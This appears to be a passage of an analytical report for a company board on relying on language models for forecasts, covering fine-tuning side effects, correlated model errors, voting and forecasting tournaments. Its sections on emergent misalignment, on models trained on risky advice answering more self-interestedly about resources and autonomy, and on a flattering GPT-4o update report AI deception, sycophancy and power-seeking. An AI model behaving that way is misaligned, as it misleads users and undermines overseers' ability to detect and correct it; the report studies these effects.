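This kind of training reduces variance and may add bias. In the board's earlier example, the answers were 0.20 too high on average and had a mean squared error of 0.0475. If training removed all the variance but pushed the average to 0.25 too high, the answers would be perfectly consistent, but the error would rise to 0.0625. Training on correct answers could reduce both bias and variance. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dierking and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes, so their results don't show how often forecasts become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

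The board can't easily find out whose opinions a developer trained into a model, either. Published rules describe what the developer intends, but the stances Bhatia and colleagues traced came from data that nobody had chosen for its opinions. General benchmarks would not help, because Liu and colleagues found no systematic link between the opinion mixture and scores on eight of them.

Models can acquire opinions from training data that contains none. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on partisan models' answers to questions in mathematics, common sense and academic subjects. The smaller models picked up some of the partisan lean in every combination tested. This is one way models from different developers could come to share mistakes.

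### Side effects of narrow training

Training on one task can change behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advising users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code presented as educational. Faulty code in the training data is therefore not enough to explain the effect.

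Domingues and colleagues measured how widely such effects vary, with eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on questions outside the subject of the training, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for deterioration:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model flattered users in 20% of replies before training and 60% after, the change is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets. Hallucination means stating invented facts.

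| Model | All eight behaviours | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.730 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.406 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | 0.271 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.262 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.425 |
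| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the change. Model size made no clear difference. The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the training method barely reached its unusual design. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 points worse on general tests. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so small differences between models are unreliable.

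One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a malicious persona that the model learned in pretraining, which fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's hidden states to measure how close each test question was to the training data, and found that after training, the model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions (the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73). Prompting a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same also cut the misalignment by about half on average.

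These results are evidence against a complete switch of character, but a persona that some questions evoke more readily than others could produce a similar gradient. If distance matters as much as Li and colleagues find, a chatbot that a consultancy has trained on poor business advice is most likely to go wrong on business questions, which are the ones the board would ask it.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 questions answered with either risky or prudent financial advice, then asked whether they would decline resources, access or autonomy that their task did not require. Self-interested or evasive answers were more common after training on risky advice than on prudent advice, by 6 percentage points in Qwen and 41 in Llama. The Qwen effect is doubtful because it is no longer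 statistically significant when Kaplan excludes replies that take no position.

Qwen may have changed by more than the 6 points measured, because it reasoned before answering, which this version of Llama does not do. In a parallel experiment, Kaplan trained Qwen on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. Compared with a copy trained only on correct advice, its self-interest score worsened by 30 points with reasoning off but by only 1 point (within the noise) with reasoning on, so about 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Testing a model that reasons at length is therefore weak evidence of how the same model responds when it answers immediately, and users don't always control whether it reasons first.

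### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

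The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People often give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. A director who wrote "I'm inclined to go ahead" might well have rated an encouraging reply highly, months before anyone could tell from the sales figures that it was wrong.

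OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI shipped the update. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. A board that asked the model about its launch plans on 23 April and again on 26 April could have received different recommendations, with no warning that the model had changed.

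OpenAI's account is weaker evidence of cause than a controlled experiment because several things changed at once and the company gives no before-and-after figures, though it had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

### What small open models show about commercial ones

Most of the experiments use open models because researchers can save their checkpoints and change one part of the training at a time. These experiments can show that a kind of training can cause a kind of change, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the change is in a commercial product. Dierking and colleagues warn that their one-sided training is not meant to represent deployed models, whose post-training combines many objectives. Domingues and colleagues measured scores from 0.001 to 0.565 under a single procedure, with no clear relation to model size, so researchers cannot simply scale up a result from an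 8-billion-parameter model.

A few results come from commercial models. Betley and colleagues worked with GPT-4o, and Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini. Under strong DPO pressure, GPT-4.1 mini could take either side on request in fewer than 25% of the dilemmas, compared with more than 80% under weak pressure. In both cases outsiders further trained a finished product, so the experiments show how such models can change but not what the developer's own training had already done. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that supervised fine-tuning plays a similar role in safety behaviour.

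The board can make a cruder comparison by asking the model the same set of questions again after each update. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the behaviour. Halving that would take four times as many questions. The best questions are about past launches whose results are known but which the model has not seen, because the board can then check whether an update made the forecasts more accurate as well as whether it changed them.

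## Tests of whether different models make the same mistakes

A board that consults models from several developers depends less on one company's decisions, because an update to one developer's model doesn't change the others. Whether their combined answer is also more accurate depends on how often the models err in the same direction on the same questions.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

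Counting how often two models agree mostly measures how accurate they are. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of a set of four-option questions, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on 1%, and on about a third of those they pick the same wrong option by chance, so they agree about 81% of the time. Two models that are each right on 60% of the questions, also with unrelated errors, agree only about 41% of the time. The more accurate pair agrees about twice as often, even though neither pair shares any misconceptions.

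Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. They took the answers from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models on standard tests. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, and the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

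The chance rates assume that all the wrong options are equally attractive, which is seldom true. If one wrong option draws 70% of the wrong answers and two others draw 15% each, two models that choose independently will pick the same option 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Much of the 60% could therefore come from how people write test questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others and that their measure ignores this.

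More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, the results imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. The effect was smaller on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. For more accurate models, a larger share of the recorded errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong, and two models that give the same correct answer are then counted as sharing an error.

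Models from different companies made the same mistakes only somewhat less often than models from the same company. On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Among the open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing a base architecture added 8. A company's name is also an unreliable guide to the underlying model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

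### Votes among several models

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows how this overlap affects a vote. In the main test, each model labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. Errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent opinions under the formula for the effective number of opinions. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time.

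The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, perhaps because they reasoned in similar ways. Keeping only the best model from each family did not help either. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Their errors correlated at 0.60, while pairs from the same developer averaged 0.44.

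By Kohli's rough estimate, ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on tasks like these, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people, because their own majority defines the right answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as correct rather than as a shared error. The models' overlap does not depend on this scoring, since the nine were worth only 1.99 votes on a test with fixed answers, where they picked the better of two replies.

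A test of legal knowledge produced a similar result with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right less often than the best model alone. The table compares this vote with the votes of Kohli's panel, which answered the other four tests.

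| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two replies | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Voting is more useful than the table suggests for someone who does not know beforehand which model is best. The 15 models averaged 74.6% on Colombian law, so the vote did almost ten points better than a model picked at random would on average, and only four models beat it. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5% on the main test, against 72.0% for their vote. A board that does not know how accurate the models have been would gain from a vote, but one that has scored several models on past launches would probably do better to use the most accurate one, or to leave the weakest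 out of the vote.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time, since the chance that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%. The figure is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answer but that no voting rule can recover it.

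### When every model fails

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* measures how often every model in a pool gets the same question wrong. Call this share of questions *β*. A vote can only select one of the answers it receives. The same is true of a router, a program that decides which model should handle each question. Neither can be right when all the available answers are wrong, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − *β*

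Any such rule can improve on the best single model by at most the share of questions that model gets wrong, minus *β*. The study tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 missed 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so *β* was 5.2%. The best model scored 83.6%, so a perfect choice among the 67 answers to each problem would have added only 11.2 points.

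The study tried four routers, which choose a model for each question, on a pool of 15 models. The most successful captured about 9% of the gain that a perfect choice would bring over always using the best model, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Two did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5 mini, acting as a router with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. The wording of a question apparently gives little indication of which model will be right when the leading ones disagree.

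A board cannot work out *β* from the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong half the time. The table shows two sets of four equally likely results.

| Four equally likely results | Error correlation of each pair | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All right; only A right; only B right; only C right | 0 | never |
| All wrong; only A wrong; only B wrong; only C wrong | 0 | 25% of the time |

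In both rows, any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, exactly as if their errors were independent. The rows differ only in the results for all three models together. In the mathematics test, the pairwise correlations implied that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of the problems, less than half the actual rate. The actual rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 8%.

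The answer format greatly affects how often all the models fail on the same question. On 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model was right every time. When the study asked the same questions without the options, every model failed on 10 of them, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Dozens of models choosing among four options will almost always include one that is right by luck, so the multiple-choice result is weak evidence of what the models know. A board that asks "What would limit first-year sales?" supplies no options, so joint failures are probably more common there than on multiple-choice tests.

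The ceiling does not apply directly to an average of forecasts, because the average can differ from every model's answer. If two models' forecasts of the launch's chances are 40% and 70%, and a well-informed estimate would be 55%, the average is right even though both forecasts are wrong. Averaging helps only when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

The same study gives some evidence for consulting different models rather than asking one repeatedly. Errors correlated at 0.80 across repeated answers from its best model, but at 0.42 across answers from six models of roughly similar accuracy. Combining three answers from different models was more accurate than combining three from the best model, by an average of 2.7 percentage points over 60 random splits of the data. But when the study combined models regardless of quality, three-model votes scored 10 points below their best member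 on the harder test, since two weak models can outvote a strong one.

### Two models that accept the same false claim

The board might have one model check claims that another has accepted, instead of counting votes. This check fails when both models accept a false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this false agreement and expresses its rate in terms of the models' accuracy and the correlation between their errors.

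The derivation takes only a few steps. Consider false claims only, and score each model 1 when it accepts the claim and 0 when it rejects it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two models' average scores, which are their rates of accepting false claims. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both accept, so the average product is the rate of false agreement. The covariance of two scores is their average product minus the product of their averages:

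covariance = false agreement − *p*₁*p*₂

Covariance also equals the correlation *r* times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Choosing more accurate models can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing more diverse ones.

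This helps to explain why mixing model families made so little difference in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of claims. The main results come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's hidden states rather than its written answers. With one type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and false agreement was 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

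Two of the families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without those two models, the rate of false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with the first probe, and 8.4% in both cases with the second. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a board would learn far more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking that the two models have different developers.

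Written answers can be worse than probe readings. On three of the sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models typically both accepted in their written answers were false, depending on the set. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judging model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones.

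Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. The board could ask two models, in separate questions, whether sales will exceed 100,000 and whether they will be 100,000 or less. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check, adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, exposed 30 to 78% of the false agreements in written answers, depending on the set of claims. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

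### What a correlation of 0.77 means for forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured whether models make the same forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers were probably in the training data. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with noise.

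The conclusion does not follow from the correlation, because both errors subtract the same outcome. As with the yes-or-no events in the earlier mathematics, this adds a shared variance of 0.25 if half the events happen. Take two sets of forecasts that have nothing to do with each other or with what happens, each with variance 0.10. For these,

error correlation = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.10) ≈ 0.71

Two random number generators with that variance would come close to Spiro's 0.77.

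Forecasts with some skill have a lower baseline. If the forecasts have the same variance and a covariance of 0.10 with the outcomes, but are otherwise unrelated, each model's errors have variance 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.15. The errors of any two models have a covariance of 0.09 and therefore a correlation of 0.60. The three models had some skill on the full set of questions, so part of the 0.77 may well reflect similar beliefs. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. The outcome is constant within each group and cannot create a correlation, so unrelated forecasts would have a correlation of zero.

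The 0.77 correlation is still useful for estimating how much averaging would improve Brier scores. By the standard formula, three forecasters with errors this correlated are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones, a little below Spiro's own figure of 1.3, so averaging them would not improve the score much. But much of the remaining error may be due to unavoidable chance.

Kim and colleagues' test on résumés has the same problem. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves. For two typical models from different companies, the differences between the model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. All the models are compared with the same human rating, so a rater who was too harsh on one applicant makes them all look too generous. If the human raters' errors vary as much as each model's own errors,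 the differences would correlate at 0.5 even for models whose own errors are unrelated.

Their hiring simulation avoids this problem because it compares only the models' rankings. When 20 employers each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. But all the employers were filling the same kind of job, so some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates who should be ranked low.

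### Whether people's errors overlap less

Spiro compares the 0.77 with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, and attributes that range to *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). That article is about averaging judgments of facts such as next quarter's unemployment rate. What appears to be an early version, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), uses about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and 28,000 forecasts by economists. These are all numbers on a continuous scale, not probabilities of yes-or-no events. Someone who knows a distance can state it with no error, but even an ideal forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance will be off by 0.4 or 0.6. The two correlations therefore probably do not measure the same thing.

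The draft's results suggest that the correlation between people's errors can be considerably higher than 0.1 to 0.3. Mannes and colleagues found that the average of the economists' forecasts had an absolute error 21% smaller than the average economist's. If the errors in a large panel have correlation *r*, the pooled error has a variance of about *r* times a member's, so its typical size is about √*r* times a member's. The economists' ratio of 0.79 thus implies an *r* of roughly 0.79², or 0.62. For the laboratory estimates, averaging reduced the error by 37%, which implies an *r* of about 0.40. The conversion is crude, partly because it counts any shared bias as correlation, but it suggests that the correlation between the economists' errors is not far below that between the models' errors.

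Other estimates for humans also depend on which experts are studied and how dependence is measured. According to INSEAD Knowledge, ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent sources, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.26 to 0.44. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) finds only modest dependence between experts in how close their forecasts come to the truth. A fair comparison would have individual Metaculus users and the models answer the same questions, and compute both correlations in the same way. Spiro had only the community's combined forecast, so the study cannot show whether three people would have been more independent than three models.

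### Whether models have influenced human forecasters

If people start taking their forecasts from similar models, a human panel could lose some of its variety. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20). But the community's later forecasts and the models' forecasts might both have been closer to the eventual outcome, especially since the models made theirs years later.

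Spiro therefore estimated the models' influence on the community forecast while controlling for movement towards the outcome. The community moved an estimated 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. A study with so few questions would detect an effect of that size only 23% of the time. The result rules out a large influence on this group over those months, but not a small one. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, and their combined forecast is a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would barely move.

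In another analysis, Spiro compared the average errors of people and models across five subjects, such as technology and health. These errors correlated at 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT's release and at −0.28 for questions resolved afterwards. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models had inherited biases people already held. However, five subjects are very few, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.92).

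This comparison is also affected by subtracting the same outcomes from people's and models' forecasts. On the older technology questions, of which there were only 16, people and models both overestimated by about 25 percentage points. If fewer of those events happened than anybody could have expected, both groups' forecasts would be too high on average for the same reason. The study gives one average model error per subject area, and about three quarters of all the questions were older. Shared outcomes would therefore make the models' pattern of errors resemble the older human pattern more than the newer one, even if the models had learned no biases from people.

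### Questions with no wrong answer

Open-ended questions such as "What could go wrong with this launch?" have many good answers, so researchers measure how similar models' answers are instead of how often they are wrong. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared responses to creative tasks. According to Kim and colleagues, they found that different models' responses resembled one another much more than different people's did. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call this tendency the *Artificial Hivemind*. According to Kohli, they found strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests both within and across model families. They also found that models are poorly calibrated as judges on questions where human raters disagree.

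Similar answers can still be good. If the main retailer's contract expires in March, every good list of risks should mention it. But a fourth or fifth model may add few points that the others missed, while a colleague from the warehouse might add several.

### Why models might share mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so different models can share its widespread misconceptions and lack the same facts. The ten hardest questions in the Colombian test include examples of missing facts. Two concerned an official resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling from after the models' training data ended. Manrique and colleagues suggest giving models access to the legal sources. A board can similarly supply its market data, since no model will have learned unpublished figures.

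Post-training could also make models more alike, because developers use similar methods and reward similar kinds of answers. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which models wrote less varied code than the code they had learned from, especially if they were trained with human feedback. This is only indirect evidence, since each developer could narrow its model's answers in a different direction. Models can also pick up opinions from other models' answers, as Liu and colleagues' small models did.

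Tempting wrong answers may explain much of the overlap. In Kohli's main test, wrongly answering "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the confusions on pairs that all nine models got wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs. In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed a question whose correct option was "none" and another whose correct option was "both", apparently because a more specific option looked plausible. But tempting options cannot explain all of the overlap, because every model still failed on 10 of the 79 science questions after *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* removed the options.

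Manrique and colleagues propose that models behave alike more because of similar ability than because of shared training lineage. They grouped models by how often they chose the same option, and the strongest models clustered together regardless of developer. This measure also counts correct answers, so the strongest models would cluster even if their errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues count only wrong answers, so their results are better evidence of a link between ability and shared errors. None of these studies can cleanly separate the causes, because finished models differ in data, size and post-training all at once. Separating them would require models that differ in only one of these.

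The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were current in June 2026. If the trend that Kim and colleagues found continues, their successors will make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common. Suppose two models' rates of accepting false claims fall from 20% to 10%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6. The chance that both accept a false claim then falls from 9.8% to 6.4%, so the pair is more reliable overall. But when one model accepts a false claim, the other also accepts it 64% of the time instead of 49%, so a second model catches a smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

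## Forecasting tournaments that pool several models

Most tests of shared mistakes use questions with known answers, often found in public documents that developers may use for training. The board needs to know how well models do on questions nobody can answer yet. Forecasting tournaments test this, and several also pool the forecasts of many models.

### Keeping the answer out of the test

In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an answer can leak into a test. The model may have seen the outcome in training, or the material supplied with the question may contain it, as when a search for background on an election returns an article written after the vote. Neither can happen if the model makes its forecast before the event. Researchers can then score the forecast against the outcome, without a human rater whose errors could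 distort the comparison. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) uses this design. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, shows how much leaked outcomes can inflate a model's accuracy. He took 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a market where people bet play money on events, and asked 15 models for probabilities without letting them search the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended, but for only 44% of those settled later. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 51%.

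This contamination exaggerated the leading models' advantage. On the first 208 questions, the average forecast of the ten commercial models had a Brier score of 0.254, while that of the five small models Douven ran locally scored 0.345, which is 35.8% worse. On 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, a gap of 8.9%. The gap shrank mainly because the commercial models did much worse on these questions. Newer models tend to have more recent training data, so tests built from past events are likely to overstate their accuracy most.

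The 8.9% may understate a leading model's advantage over a small one for a board today. No model had web access, so all of them had to forecast from old information, and a more capable model may make better use of fresh news.

### Twelve models and 925 people

In late 2023, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues compared twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several much smaller ones, with the human forecasters in a three-month Metaculus tournament (*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024). Each model answered 31 yes-or-no questions three times within two days of their opening, and the median of all the answers to a question became the models' joint forecast. The joint forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the human median (*p* = 0.85). The tournament had 925 human forecasters, but that figure counts everyone who made at least one forecast, so fewer may have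 answered any particular question.

With 31 questions, "statistically indistinguishable" is a weak result. The scores had standard deviations of 0.12 for the models and 0.19 for the people, so the standard error of the difference is about

√((0.12² + 0.19²)/31) ≈ 0.04

The results are therefore compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.09 for the people to a lead of 0.07 for the models. The models' joint forecast was only 0.05 better than answering 50% every time, so the test might have missed a lead for the people larger than the models' lead over guessing. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 would take about 500 questions. A question-by-question comparison might have needed fewer, since both crowds forecast the same events.

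The benefit of pooling is also uncertain. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the pool that included it, but 31 questions are too few to establish that it is more accurate, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would score better. The models also shared a bias toward predicting that events would happen, which taking the median could not remove. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

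In a second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 made a forecast, saw the human median and then revised. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But the models weighed the new information less well than a simple average did. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median gave 0.13 and 0.14, significantly better than the revised forecasts.

### Bots against professional forecasters

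Today's tournaments test bots, which are programs that developers build on one or more models, usually with web search and detailed instructions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a tournament that repeats every four months, in which selected professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but lets the professionals see and discuss one another's. It then compares the pooled forecast of the best ten bots with that of the professionals, using the score

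100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The first two columns come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column shows each score as the probability the bots would typically have given to the actual outcome when the professionals gave it 70%.

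| Season | Bots' score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but not in either season of 2026. For summer 2026 the two-sided *p*-value is 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 6 points in either direction, so the bots might be somewhat worse or somewhat better than the professionals. Even if they trailed by 6 points, that would be like giving about 66% where the professionals gave 70%, a much smaller gap than a year earlier.

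The best individual forecasters were still human. On a leaderboard that ranked professionals and bots together, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd in the spring 2026 cup. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants, but only in the middle of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the same cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the result, but a year earlier he had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.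 He now thinks they are close. One season is limited evidence, but the gap between the two bots suggests that how a developer builds a bot matters a lot. A director who types a question into a chatbot should therefore not expect the accuracy of a bot that does well in tournaments.

### How fair is the comparison with superforecasters?

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its dataset questions concern regularly updated figures such as share prices, and its market questions come from forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, ranks a system from Cassi AI first. That system searches for news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning and produce a final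 probability. The difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (one-sided *p* = 0.41). The same is true for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (*p* = 0.14 to 0.16). The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. It adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas its own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. The institute acknowledges that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment fears that another round of the same kind would only produce newer forecasts that go out of date in turn.

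These are sound objections to ForecastBench, but they don't explain the Metaculus results. Metaculus's professionals answer new questions every season and can discuss them, but the best bots have nearly caught up. Good Judgment itself cited these professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026.

The human baseline for market questions also comes from just 57 settled questions that the superforecasters answered, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data. The AI systems answered different questions. To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score on the same questions, which gives the superforecasters 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173 and Cassi's system −0.0220. The difference is about 0.005, much smaller than the 95% confidence interval around each figure, which is about 0.034 wide.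 Cassi's first place on market questions is therefore weak evidence that its system is more accurate than the superforecasters.

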